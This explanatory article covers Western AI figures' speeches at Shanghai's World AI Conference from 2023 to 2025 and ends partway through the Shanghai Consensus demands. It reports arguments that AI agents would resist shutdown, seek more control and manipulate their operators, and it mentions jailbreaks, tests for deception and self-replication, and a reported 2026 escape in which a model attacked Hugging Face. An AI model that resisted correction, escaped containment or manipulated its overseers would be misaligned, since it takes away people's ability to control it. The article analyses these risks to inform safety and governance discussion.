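# Western AI figures at Shanghai's World AI Conference, 2023–2025

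## What is the World AI Conference, and which Western figures addressed it?

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is a yearly conference and trade fair on artificial intelligence in Shanghai, organised by Chinese ministries, national science bodies and the Shanghai city government. Much of it showcases Chinese industry, with robots, language models and meetings between start-ups and investors, but it also includes speeches, and between 2023 and 2025 some of the best-known people in Western AI spoke there. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, spoke in 2023. Yoshua Bengio spoke in 2024 and again in 2025, when Geoffrey Hinton and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also spoke. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Several of the speakers talked about the dangers of AI and about working with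 China to reduce them, while the US government was trying to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China.

### From industrial policy to state occasion

WAIC began in 2018 as an instrument of industrial policy. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, traces it to China's 2017 national AI plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Shanghai published its own measures within months, and its 2019–2021 action plan tasked WAIC with attracting innovation resources to the city from around the world. The conference also had a smaller diplomatic role from the start. In a letter to the first conference, President Xi Jinping called AI an opportunity that also raised problems of law, security, employment and ethics, and asked countries to work on them together.

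WAIC had already hosted a Western celebrity in 2019, when Musk debated the future of AI with Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. The state-run newspaper China Daily treated the debate as the main event of the 2019 conference in its retrospective on WAIC, *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025).

The conference's purpose widened, as its list of hosts shows. In 2023, the city's partners were the planning commission, the industry and science ministries, the internet regulator and three scientific bodies (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2023). By 2025, the foreign ministry, the education ministry and the commission that supervises state-owned companies had joined them (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025). Between those editions, the organisers lengthened the English title to "World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance", and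 a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, helped present the 2024 edition to the press.

The politicians who attended also became more senior. At the 2023 opening, the senior guests were Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, and its mayor, according to *WAIC 2023* (She, 2023). Chen sits on the 24-member Politburo, but the conference was in his own city. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, opened the 2024 conference before about 1,000 people and opened it again in 2025. No official of his rank had attended before 2024, according to the *Special Edition* (2025) on that year's WAIC by Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. Xi Jinping attended in person in 2026.

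### Why the session matters

The organisers describe the programme with the formula "1+1+2+10+N". In 2023 it stood for an opening ceremony, a closing ceremony, two plenary sessions, ten themed forums and an open-ended number of "ecosystem" forums. In the 2025 version, the first item also included a main forum, a high-level meeting on AI governance took the closing ceremony's place, and government bodies ran the ten or so forums below the plenaries. The conference also has an exhibition, which grew from 50,000 square metres and some 400 exhibitors in 2023 to 70,000 square metres and more than 800 exhibitors in 2025.

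Speeches at WAIC can carry very different levels of official backing. The main forum effectively continues the opening ceremony and, according to Concordia AI, has strong support from several ministries. The plenaries rank next, followed by more than 100 smaller forums, many of them organised by outside institutions. Bengio spoke in 2024 at a forum hosted by Concordia AI, so his appearance is mainly evidence of what Concordia AI wanted and what the organisers would allow. His keynote at the 2025 main forum is better evidence of what the state was willing to endorse publicly. The difference is one of degree, since a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government gave the opening remarks at the 2024 forum.

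The rank of events also measures change better than their number. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, but in 2025 one of the two plenaries was titled "Development and Safety". Concordia AI considers it the first main forum or plenary to deal explicitly with AI safety. In 2024, one of the three top forums had covered global AI governance, a broader subject that includes trade, standards and access to the technology. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes, organised the 2025 plenary. An official of the planning commission told the audience that the coalition had the government's support.

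None of this shows who heard the speeches. *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the premier toured the exhibition hall after the 2024 ceremony, so he may have missed later speeches.

### Three terms and a trade dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), one of three ideas that recur in the speeches, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Not all speakers used the term this way. In 2023, Musk defined it as AI smarter than all humans at everything, a much more demanding standard, so forecasts based on the two definitions are not interchangeable.

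Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against human wishes and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. This could happen even when the system is given an ordinary task, because it has a reason to keep itself running until the task is done. Hinton made this argument in his 2025 keynote, according to *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025). In the same main forum, the Chinese engineer Zheng Nanning warned that an AI system in charge of its own training might improve faster than people can predict or supervise. Misuse is a separate problem, in which the system does what its user asks but the user intends harm, such as making a biological weapon.

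Red lines are things that AI systems must never do or be built to do, such as copying themselves without permission. In China, the phrase can refer to a political principle or a technical threshold. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* records that Li Qiang used it in the political sense at Davos in January 2024, when he called human control of AI a red line. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading state-backed institute, uses it for thresholds that engineers can test a model against, with "yellow lines" as early warnings. A government can easily agree to the principle, but agreement on the thresholds would require someone to run the tests and someone else to believe the results.

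The US and China were in dispute over AI hardware in all three years. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It tightened the rules a year later. Large AI models need great numbers of these chips, so the limits directly affect what Chinese companies can build. In his speech at WAIC 2024, Li called for "free trade in equipment" and stable supply chains. He named no country in the official summary, but the reference to the US was clear.

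How well the controls worked is in dispute. Analysts interviewed by the German broadcaster DW in 2026 pointed out that chips reach China through a grey market and that Chinese firms rent computing power abroad. One of them, Paul Triolo, judged that the policy had failed on many levels. Yet *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), to which he contributed, is about how Chinese companies work around a shortage of computing power. The two findings are compatible, since the controls can burden Chinese firms and still miss their aim. Any Western speaker who called for cooperation between the United States and China in Shanghai did so while the United States was restricting China's access to chips, the main input to AI.

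### The speakers

The table lists the main Western speakers. "Not confirmed" means the published accounts name the speaker but do not make clear which session he or she addressed, or whether he or she attended in person.

| Year | Speaker | Role at the time | Session | Mode | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Elon Musk | Chief executive, Tesla | Opening ceremony | Video | AGI; China's talent |
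| 2023 | Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | Talk with Yu Kai of Horizon Robotics; level not confirmed | Video | AGI and future standards |
| 2023 | Saif Rahman | President, IEEE (engineers' association) | Talk with Harry Shum, formerly of Microsoft; level not confirmed | Not confirmed | AI safety |
| 2024 | Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal | Smaller forum (Concordia AI) | Not confirmed | International report on AI safety |
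| 2024 | Dawn Song | Professor, UC Berkeley | Smaller forum (Concordia AI) | Not confirmed | Weaknesses of safety methods |
| 2024 | Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Smaller forum (Concordia AI) | Not confirmed | International cooperation |
| 2024 | Raj Reddy | Computer scientist, Turing Award winner | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | AI as an aid to human ability |
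| 2024 | Manuel Blum | Computer scientist, Turing Award winner | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | A model of consciousness |
| 2024 | Sassine Ghazi | Chief executive, Synopsys (chip-design software) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | AI and the chip industry |
| 2024 | Stephen Schwarzman | Chief executive, Blackstone (investment firm) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | AI and company valuations |
| 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, University of Toronto | Main forum; both plenaries | In person | Loss of control |
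| 2025 | Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive, Google | Main forum, with Harry Shum | In person | US–China cooperation |
| 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal | Main forum; safety plenary | Not confirmed | AI safety |
| 2025 | Stuart Russell | Professor, UC Berkeley | Main forum panel | Not confirmed | AI safety |
| 2025 | Craig Mundie | Former chief research and strategy officer, Microsoft | Main forum panel | In person | AI safety |
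| 2025 | Gillian Hadfield | Professor, Johns Hopkins University | Main forum panel | Not confirmed | AI safety |
| 2025 | David Patterson | Computer scientist, Turing Award winner | Safety plenary | Not confirmed | AI safety and governance |
| 2025 | Anne Bouverot | France's special envoy for AI | Opening | Not confirmed | AI and inequality between countries |

Musk and LeCun both addressed the 2023 conference by video link, according to Yicai Global (2023), a Shanghai business news service. Hinton's presence in 2025 is equally well documented. *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), published by the Shanghai Municipal Government, includes a photograph of him beside Chen Jining on 24 July, two days before the opening, on what was apparently his first visit to China. Schmidt and Mundie were at the same meeting, so they probably addressed the conference in person too, but this is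 an inference.

Musk's 2023 video is his last confirmed speech at WAIC. Thome writes that Musk remained a high-level participant until 2025, but cites no speech from 2024 or 2025. Musk does not appear in the foreign ministry's list of notable guests at the 2024 opening or in Concordia AI's account of the 2025 main forum, though neither is complete. Thome may have meant Tesla, which exhibited in 2024.

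A week before the 2023 conference, the city announced that Patterson, Blum, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis and the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt had confirmed their attendance. The table omits all four for that year because advance publicity is not reliable evidence that someone spoke.

The speakers' roles changed as WAIC's political standing rose. Musk, LeCun, Ghazi and Schwarzman all held senior posts at large American companies when they spoke. The Americans in the 2025 rows are professors and former executives, who could speak freely but couldn't make commitments on behalf of a company.

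### The record of the speeches

Recordings are the best evidence, but they cover only part of the programme. Concordia AI put the speeches from its 2024 forum on YouTube and summarised them in Concordia AI (2024). There is also a full recording of the 2025 safety plenary. Readers can use these recordings to check what Bengio said at both events.

Press reports cover the more prominent sessions, but selectively and in condensed form. China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) summarized Hinton's keynote in a few lines and quoted only one sentence directly. Translation introduces further inaccuracies. Schmidt's best-known remark from 2025, about how far Chinese AI had come since his visit in 2023, is known from a Chinese report by the state news agency Xinhua, which Thome translated back into English. The translation probably conveys his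 meaning but cannot reproduce his exact wording. The English version of an article by Zhang (2024) calls Raj Reddy "Roger Reddy" and Sassine Ghazi "Gai Sixin". Such texts are reliable only for the general meaning of a speech.

Official readouts, the summaries that a host writes and releases after a meeting or speech, are reliable on who met whom and on what day, but much less reliable on what people said. The organisers never published the full text of Li Qiang's 2025 address. According to the readouts of Hinton's two meetings with Chinese officials, he warned of "multiple safety risks", but Concordia AI observed that the readouts don't specify which ones.

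Concordia AI's reports on WAIC are the most detailed in English, and its staff attended the opening ceremonies in both 2024 and 2025. But Concordia also hosts forums and promotes safety research at the conference, and it reports on the part that interests it. Someone who read only its reports might not realize that WAIC is a very large trade fair rather than a safety conference.

On 10 July 2025, the city government said that more than 1,200 guests from over 30 countries and regions had confirmed they would attend that year's conference. On 26 July, one China Daily article repeated that figure and another gave 1,572 guests from 73 countries and regions. The official figure is safer, but it counts acceptances two weeks before the conference. It also doesn't show that WAIC was growing, since the city had claimed over 1,400 guests for 2023. The 2024 conference ran from 4 to 7 July, according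 to the organisers in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024), though Zhang says it ended on 6 July. The 2025 conference ran from 26 to 28 July, and the exhibition stayed open a day longer.

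## What did Musk, LeCun and the 2024 speakers say?

WAIC's opening ceremony on 6 July 2023 included an eight-minute video from Elon Musk, who wanted regulators to oversee the most powerful AI. Yann LeCun, who spoke the same day, wanted developers to publish such AI for anyone to use.

### Musk's eight minutes

Musk began by saying that machines' computing power was growing explosively and the gap between them and biological brains was widening, so human intelligence would make up an ever smaller share of all the thinking done on Earth. He said humanity was in one of its most profound periods of change, according to 徐 (2023), in *浪潮翻涌，握住未来发展“金钥匙*, a page of the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao with the fullest account of the speech. The growth was real, but the argument treats computing power as if it were intelligence. A data centre that streams films does an enormous number of calculations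 without thinking. The ratio does support the weaker point that if somebody works out how to write programs that think, the hardware to run a great many of them will already exist.

Musk then turned to robots. He expected a very large number of them and thought they might at some point outnumber people. *Elon Musk says he has faith in China’s ability to develop AI* (Qu and Cao, 2023) quoted him as adding that "we need to be careful" so that the change benefits humanity. Tesla was developing a humanoid robot, Optimus, for tedious, repetitive and dangerous work. *Automatons, for the people, shine at conference* (Wang, 2023), a report on the robots at the show, opened with his promise that enough such machines would bring an era of abundance in which people got whatever they wanted at once. Tesla hoped to sell these robots, so Musk was also promoting a product when he made these forecasts.

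Musk said that an ordinary car is used for 10 to 12 hours a week, while a self-driving one could be used for 50 to 60, about five times as long. These figures are uncertain, because TMTPost's *Musk Says Tesla's Full Self-Driving Tech Available By Yearend* (2023) gives 10 to 20 hours rising to as many as 168, which is every hour in the week. Musk offered to license the technology to other carmakers and said that Tesla was "very close" to driving without human supervision. He thought it would reach "level four or five" later in 2023. On the engineers' scale of zero to five, a level-four car needs no human help in most circumstances and a level-five car is fully autonomous. He called the date "only speculation", and TechNode (2023) pointed out that he had missed earlier ones.

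Musk had made one of those earlier forecasts at WAIC 2020, where he was confident that Tesla could achieve the basic functions of level five within the year, according to 42HOW's *Tesla will conduct original Autopilot development in China* (2020). The 2023 forecast failed too. When Musk flew to China in April 2024, reportedly to lobby for approval of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system there, the system still needed a driver's constant supervision (Fortune, 2024). Musk presumably knew more about Tesla's cars than about AGI, and he was wrong about the cars twice, so his predicted dates deserve some skepticism. These errors don't undermine his worry about AGI, which does not depend on a date.

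Musk told the Shanghai audience that AGI was a different matter from cars and humanoid robots. Using his stronger definition, he asked them to imagine AGI running on tens of thousands or even millions of advanced computers. He said such a "superintelligence" would be more capable than people and therefore carry risks, so it needed regulatory oversight. *The World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2023* (He, 2023) quotes his warning in English that "there's some chance of a negative future". Musk didn't explain why a more capable system would act against people; Hinton gave a reason at WAIC two years later. None of these accounts mentions Musk naming a regulator or a rule. Earlier in 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, as *Musk predicts China’s AI capabilities will be strong, reports say* (Fox Business, 2023) noted. That demand was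 much more specific than oversight, and he seems not to have repeated it in Shanghai.

He finished by saying that China would be "great at anything it puts its mind into", including AI, and Chinese newspapers put the compliment in their headlines. His forecast that China will have very strong AI was incomplete, because he did not mention the American export controls on the chips that AI would run on. Washington was reportedly considering tighter controls, along with limits on Chinese access to cloud computing. Musk had reasons to be tactful, since China was Tesla's largest market outside the United States and the foreign minister, Qin Gang, had received him in Beijing in May.

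Six days after the speech, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. In an online conversation on 14 July, he said it would try to build a "good AGI" as an alternative to the work of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. He also said he had stressed the importance of regulation in recent meetings with senior Chinese officials, according to DW's *马斯克：xAI将与推特、特斯拉密切合作* (2023). He told two members of the US Congress that China was "definitely interested" in a cooperative international framework for regulating AI, according to TechCentral's *China interested in international AI framework* (2023). Both statements are Musk's own account of private talks, but they fit what he said elsewhere. That November he called for regulation again at the British government's AI safety summit, conceding that it "will be annoying", according to Seal's *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* (2023).

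xAI's record suggests that Musk meant the warning but put competition first. Fortune (2025) judged that he had put speed before safety to catch up with a rival, and described how xAI's chatbot, Grok, attacked Jews on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler" before staff removed most of the posts. If even a founder who expects danger hurries, voluntary restraint by companies is worth little, and the case for outside oversight gets stronger.

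### LeCun's case for open source

LeCun spoke with Yu Kai, the founder of the Chinese company Horizon Robotics. A report of the conversation gives his conclusion, that open source is the only way to make AI platforms safe, beneficial and useful, but not his reasoning, which he explained in other talks around that time.

LeCun used the term "open source" to include publishing a trained model so that other people can run and alter it. He told an audience in Hong Kong in November 2023 that people would come to deal with the digital world entirely through AI assistants, which would hold "a repository of all human knowledge and culture". He argued that anything so central is shared infrastructure, like the internet, and that its platforms must therefore be open, according to HKUST (2023), the university that co-hosted the event. In his view, openness would also promote diversity, and the danger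 is that a few companies will decide what everybody's assistant says. LeCun had made the case for open code and trained models to a US Senate committee that September, according to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*.

These arguments bear on whether open platforms are beneficial and useful, but showing that they are safe takes further premises. One is that the systems of 2023 were too limited to be very dangerous. At a Beijing conference that June, covered in Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), LeCun argued that they could not reason or plan. In Hong Kong he said that human-level AI was years or decades away and that robots would not take over the world. He also expected engineers to abandon the current designs before then. The new designs would plan their actions to meet an objective, and slides by LeCun (2024) describe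 them as controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" (extra training that adjusts how an existing model behaves). In a later session, summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he said that open models let outsiders look for faults.

People who fear loss of control dispute most of this. A developer cannot recall a published model. If tests a year later show that it deceives its users, copies will already be on thousands of machines, and nobody will be able to correct or shut down all of them. Outsiders can inspect an open model, but they can also remove its safeguards with further training. The promise of safer designs is little comfort if companies first build dangerous systems with the old designs.

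In reply, LeCun's side makes the good point that closed models require the public to trust the few firms that own them. I think the disagreement is mostly about timing.

 

The disagreement depends largely on how capable the model is. Publishing a weak model carries little risk and brings useful scrutiny, but a single release of a model that could escape human control might be irreversible. The phrase "only way" doesn't account for that difference. LeCun's argument also depended heavily on his forecast, which changed. In the session that Digital Watch summarised, he thought human-level AI possible within five to ten years.

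There was also a commercial motive for opening models. Harry Shum, who shared the stage in Hong Kong, observed that the leading company in an industry will not want to open its models, while the runner-up has to think about it. LeCun's employer, Meta, was trying to catch up with OpenAI at the time. The argument for open models had added appeal for a Chinese audience because the American controls covered chips but not published models.

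### The safety forum of July 2024

The Beijing-based group Concordia AI ran the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum on 5 July 2024, with Western and Chinese specialists on the same panels. Yoshua Bengio presented the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* and stressed its finding that current technical methods for reducing the risks fall short. According to Concordia AI, he responded by calling for international cooperation, risk thresholds that trigger a stop or extra protection, early-warning mechanisms to show when a system is approaching those thresholds, and investment in AI that is safe by design.

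LeCun also hoped for safety by design. Bengio's other requests cover the years before anyone achieves it, when companies will be releasing systems that nobody knows how to make safe. Those requests also have a weakness, because the usefulness of a threshold depends on how well developers can test whether a model has crossed it.

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, stressed how fragile existing safeguards are against attacks. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can often find an input that gets round the training. She presented two newer tools, representation control and activation steering, which act on a model's internal states while it runs instead of relying on the responses it learned in training. For the longer term, she wanted systems with provable guarantees. She also asked for early detection of AI agents that adopt dangerous subgoals, such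 as seeking power, while pursuing a user's goal. Her fellow panellists, three Chinese researchers, agreed that present techniques could not ensure safety.

Her argument counts against LeCun's, since an attacker who has a copy of the model has more ways to attack it. Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, defended openness at the same forum. She said transparency helps safety because it leads to better datasets and lets scientists review one another's work. Both points can be true, but neither is enough to determine which models are too dangerous to publish.

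By contrast, no reliable record shows a Western speaker discussing risk or cooperation at the 2024 main forum, though Concordia AI's account of the opening covers Li Qiang and Chen Jining.

### Agreement, or safety in parallel

By then, the American and Chinese governments had begun an official dialogue on AI. Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University both acknowledged that the two sides may have entered it with different expectations, though Concordia AI does not report what these were. Cuéllar thought both countries had an interest in sharing good practice on safety and testing. Xue said China was open to working with everyone and wanted a place in global discussions. Both saw value in talks between experts outside government channels.

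Matt Sheehan, a researcher at Carnegie, turned that preference into a strategy, arguing for "safety in parallel" ahead of "safety by agreement". If both governments worried that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, safety by agreement would have their leaders first sign a commitment to keep such models off the market, and each would want proof that the other was complying. Under safety in parallel, specialists from the two countries would compare their tests for this ability, then press their own laboratories and regulators to adopt the better one, so neither country would have to trust the other's promise. Sheehan did not rule out a high-level agreement, but he thought leaders would struggle to reach one immediately and that work among experts could help prepare for it.

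This suits precautions that each country wants anyway. It offers less where a precaution puts a laboratory at a disadvantage, because one that delays a release on its own may let a competitor abroad take the lead. Sheehan's remarks the day before, at a WAIC forum run by Tsinghua University, had shown another difficulty. *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Tsinghua University I-AIIG, 2024) reports him saying that American academics lack computing power and have few ways into policymaking, while Chinese scholars play a larger part. He concluded that countries need to deal with AI governance at home first. Exchange between experts helps only if they can influence their governments, and by his account the American ones were badly placed to do so.

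Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Canadian think tank CIGI, called for globally binding agreements through the United Nations at the Tsinghua forum. At Concordia AI's forum, he presented a draft framework convention under which countries would accept general principles first and negotiate protocols on particular problems later. This would make the convention easier to sign but leave the hard bargaining for later. Robert Trager of Oxford proposed international safety standards backed by a reporting regime that would give countries a reason to adopt them. He added that not every question about AI needs an international answer.

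The forum's session on testing came closest to what Sheehan had in mind. Chris Meserole, who led the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, advised testers to measure marginal risk, the danger a system adds beyond what a person could already do with, say, a web search. Wei Kai, of a Chinese state research institute, described a benchmark his institute had built partly to check models against red lines. Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Laboratory said scientists still had a poor understanding of the risks of large models. The speakers agreed that existing tests were inadequate and ad hoc.

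A year earlier, the conference's best-known contribution on AI risk was a celebrity's video calling for oversight in general terms. In this session, which had much lower political rank, Meserole and Qiao both asked for international cooperation on testing. Meserole asked for a "shared vocabulary" so that testers in different countries would mean the same thing by "red-teaming", which is attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.

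## What did Hinton, Schmidt and the other 2025 speakers say?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, addressed WAIC's main forum on 26 July 2025. His keynote, "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?", opened with the history of AI and ended with a proposal to governments. In it, he gave a reason for the danger that Musk had asserted without explanation.

### Why Hinton thinks language models understand

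Hinton began with two old ideas about intelligence. On the logical view, thinking is reasoning, which means applying rules to symbols. On the biological view, which he attributed to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, learning comes first, and a network learns by changing the strength of the connections between its neurons. Psychologists also had a theory that a word's meaning is a set of features. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", for instance, share nearly all their features.

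Hinton built the 1985 model to try to explain how people understand words. It gave each word a set of features and used the features of one word to predict the next. It stored no sentences, so everything it learned about language was in how the features interacted. Other researchers later scaled the method up, Google invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models), and OpenAI showed what it could do. Hinton called large language models the descendants of his small one. They take in more words and have more layers, and he thinks they understand language much as people do.

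Hinton explained language understanding by comparing words to Lego bricks. People build models of things from words as a child builds a car from bricks, but words have thousands of dimensions and change shape to fit the words around them. In "she paid the cheque in at the bank", the word "cheque" shifts "bank" towards its financial meaning and away from rivers. Understanding a sentence, in his account, means finding shapes for all its words that fit together.

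This is a good reply to anyone who thinks language models only paste together stored sentences, although large ones do memorise some passages. It is weaker evidence for the 1985 model as a theory of human understanding, because its descendants' success at predicting words doesn't prove that brains work the same way. Hinton's warning doesn't depend on whether AI understands anything, since an agent that plans and persuades well could be dangerous either way.

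Hinton made a bolder claim the same day, in a dialogue with Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, at a WAIC plenary (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC*, 2025). He said that chatbots that handle images as well as text are "already conscious", according to zhangxinyue's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Multimodal Chatbots Are Already Conscious in Shanghai* (2025). He argued that people misunderstand even everyday words, such as "horizontal" and "vertical". A randomly tilted rod is about 115 times as likely to be within a degree of horizontal as within a degree of vertical, because it can lie flat while pointing in any compass direction but can stand upright in only one way. Most people assume the two directions are equally common. The example shows that people can use a word correctly and still have a false theory about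 it, but it gives no reason to think that the true theory of consciousness would include chatbots.

### A hundred bits a second

Hinton then compared how people and machines pass on what they know. A brain runs on about 30 watts, but its knowledge fits only its own neurons, so nobody can copy it into another brain. Digital computers use much more power to make every transistor behave predictably, which lets any suitable machine run the same network. If the hardware is destroyed, the network's weights (the numbers that record the strengths of its connections) will work just as well on another machine.

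People have to share knowledge through language. Hinton estimated that a sentence holds about 100 bits of information, so a speaker passes on at most about 100 bits a second, even to a listener who understands everything. He likened this to distillation, a technique used by the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which a small network learns to imitate the answers of a large one. Identical copies of a network can share knowledge much faster. Each copy learns from different material, then the copies average the changes to their weights, so each one gains some of what all the others learned.

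A model with a trillion weights, a size chosen here for illustration, takes up 16 trillion bits if each weight is stored as a 16-bit number. Sending those bits at Hinton's rate of 100 bits a second would take about 5,000 years. A data-centre link that carries 100 gigabits a second is a billion times as fast and would take 160 seconds.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in knowledge, because much of what the copies exchange is redundant and a short sentence can draw on everything the listener already knows. For example, "The bridge is out" changes a driver's whole route. But even if the true gap were a thousand times smaller, it would still be a million to one. A more serious limit is that averaging works only between copies of the same network, so rival companies can't pool what their models have learned this way unless they share the model.

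### Survival, control and the off switch

Hinton then turned to agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to Jin and Qian, he said they will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them, and that they "hope to gain more control" to achieve those goals. Nobody has to program in a desire to survive. If a company tells an agent to keep its website running, for example, a shutdown would make the agent fail, and wider permissions would help it succeed.

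The reasoning applies less well to small tasks. An agent that translates one document has little to gain from running for another year. But companies want agents for long, open-ended jobs, where the argument is strongest. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, an incident that Graylin and colleagues mention in their account of that year's WAIC. The attack is evidence that agents may cross limits to complete a task, but not that they want to survive.

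Hinton thought it unrealistic to rely on switching off a system more intelligent than its operators, because the system would talk them out of it. People would be like three-year-olds dealing with adults, he said, and "manipulating a three-year-old is very easy". Persuasion would be less likely to prevent a shutdown triggered by a timer or controlled by several people. But people also decide whether to keep the timer, and a system they depended on every day would have many chances to argue for removing it.

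Hinton compared humanity's position to keeping a tiger cub as a pet. The cub is cute, but the owner must either train it never to attack or get rid of it before it grows up. He ruled out getting rid of AI because it is too useful in medicine, education and the search for new materials, and because other countries would keep it if one country gave it up. LeCun, who expects engineers to design AI systems that people can control, would presumably reject the comparison.

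The choice also leaves out the option of building a different kind of AI. In his dialogue with Zhou, Hinton praised AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and expected similar breakthroughs in climate science and quantum mechanics. AlphaFold is a specialised tool that doesn't need to plan or persuade anyone. Some of the benefits on Hinton's list could come from such tools, without agents that pursue their own goals. His point about other countries still holds, since a government that allowed only narrow tools couldn't make the rest follow.

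### Would every country share the remedy?

Hinton proposed an international community of AI safety institutes that would study how to train highly intelligent AI to be benevolent. Each country would do the research on its own territory and share the results. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to train AI this way. He expected little cooperation on cyberattacks, lethal weapons or disinformation, where national interests conflict. But he told the news service Yicai that all countries want to prevent an AI takeover, so any country that found a good way to do so "would be very happy to share it".

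Much of this is plausible. An AI system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans, and one that escaped from an American laboratory could harm people in China, so a country that shared a remedy would also protect itself. The plan also requires little trust because, like Sheehan's "safety in parallel", it lets each country work on its own systems without inspecting anyone else's.

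But a government that wants to avoid an AI takeover must also think the danger is close enough to justify the resources needed to prevent it. In late 2024 Hinton had suggested devoting at least a third of computing resources to keeping AI in line with human intentions. A laboratory in a close race might accept another country's method for doing this but refuse to commit that much computing to it. Some governments also have other worries. Anne Bouverot, France's AI envoy, told the opening session that AI must not worsen existing inequalities and should help the countries that risk "continuing to lag behind", according to China Daily.

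Hinton's premise is harder to defend when a country is holding back its most powerful military AI because it fears losing control of it. A rival that shared a reliable remedy would remove that fear, and would then face a powerful system that its enemy could control. A government that feared the other country more than AI might therefore keep the remedy secret, so Hinton's premise requires governments to fear AI more.

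It also needs safety methods that don't reveal how to make models more capable. Hinton told Zhou that developers might use separate techniques for intelligence and kindness, so that countries could compete on the first and share the second. Current practice gives this idea mixed support. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers to make them refuse harmful requests, but the same training makes them better at following instructions, which is a commercial advantage. Safety tests are easier to share because other countries can use them without learning how to build a stronger model, though finding that a model is dangerous doesn't show developers how to make it kind. At the same plenary, Zhou's laboratory presented a framework for managing severe risks, along with a technical report on tests of 18 large models for signs of deception, self-replication and other dangers, according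 to Concordia AI.

Hinton was unsure whether a method for making models kind would keep working as they improved. He compared it to Newton's laws, which work well at low speeds but fail near the speed of light. zhangxinyue quotes him as saying the whole idea "may not be true, but it's worth serious research". If each generation of models needs a new method, the developer with the strongest model will usually need one first and be best placed to find it. That developer also has the most to lose by explaining how its model works.

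A year later, the Asia Society, an American non-profit, published evidence against Hinton's premise. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended WAIC 2026 and spoke to people close to China's regulators, found that by "safety" they mainly meant security and control of information. Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with the rules. In the piece, written with colleagues, Graylin concluded that proposals about loss of control were therefore "unlikely to gain traction", while joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks might do better. This nearly reverses Hinton's ranking of the subjects. The two views are partly compatible, because Hinton meant attacks between states and Graylin meant attacks by criminals and terrorists, whom every state would like to stop.

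Graylin's co-authors were more hopeful. Paul Triolo thought Chinese discussion had begun to take loss of control more seriously since 2025, and Xi Jinping used the term in his speech to the 2026 conference. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on AI risk, translates his call as "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, noted in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of the risk in connection with AI. She also warned that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Two governments that both promise to keep AI under human control could therefore be working on different problems.

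On this evidence, Hinton was right that no government wants an AI takeover, but he was too quick to conclude that governments would therefore cooperate to prevent one. Joint work on misuse looks like an easier place to start, and it would give the two countries' experts practice in comparing tests.

### The Shanghai Consensus

In the week before his keynote, Hinton attended the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. The fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July, produced a statement that became known as the Shanghai Consensus. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories. Besides Hinton, they include Bengio, Stuart Russell, the Chinese Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying. Sam Bowman of the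 American company Anthropic and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun, also signed. So did two staff members of a state research institute that tests AI. Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory co-hosted the meeting, attended but is not on the list.

The statement makes three demands, which IDAIS summarises:

- Developers should give assurance that advanced models are safe, through rigorous tests, deliberate attacks on their own systems, and monitoring before and after release.
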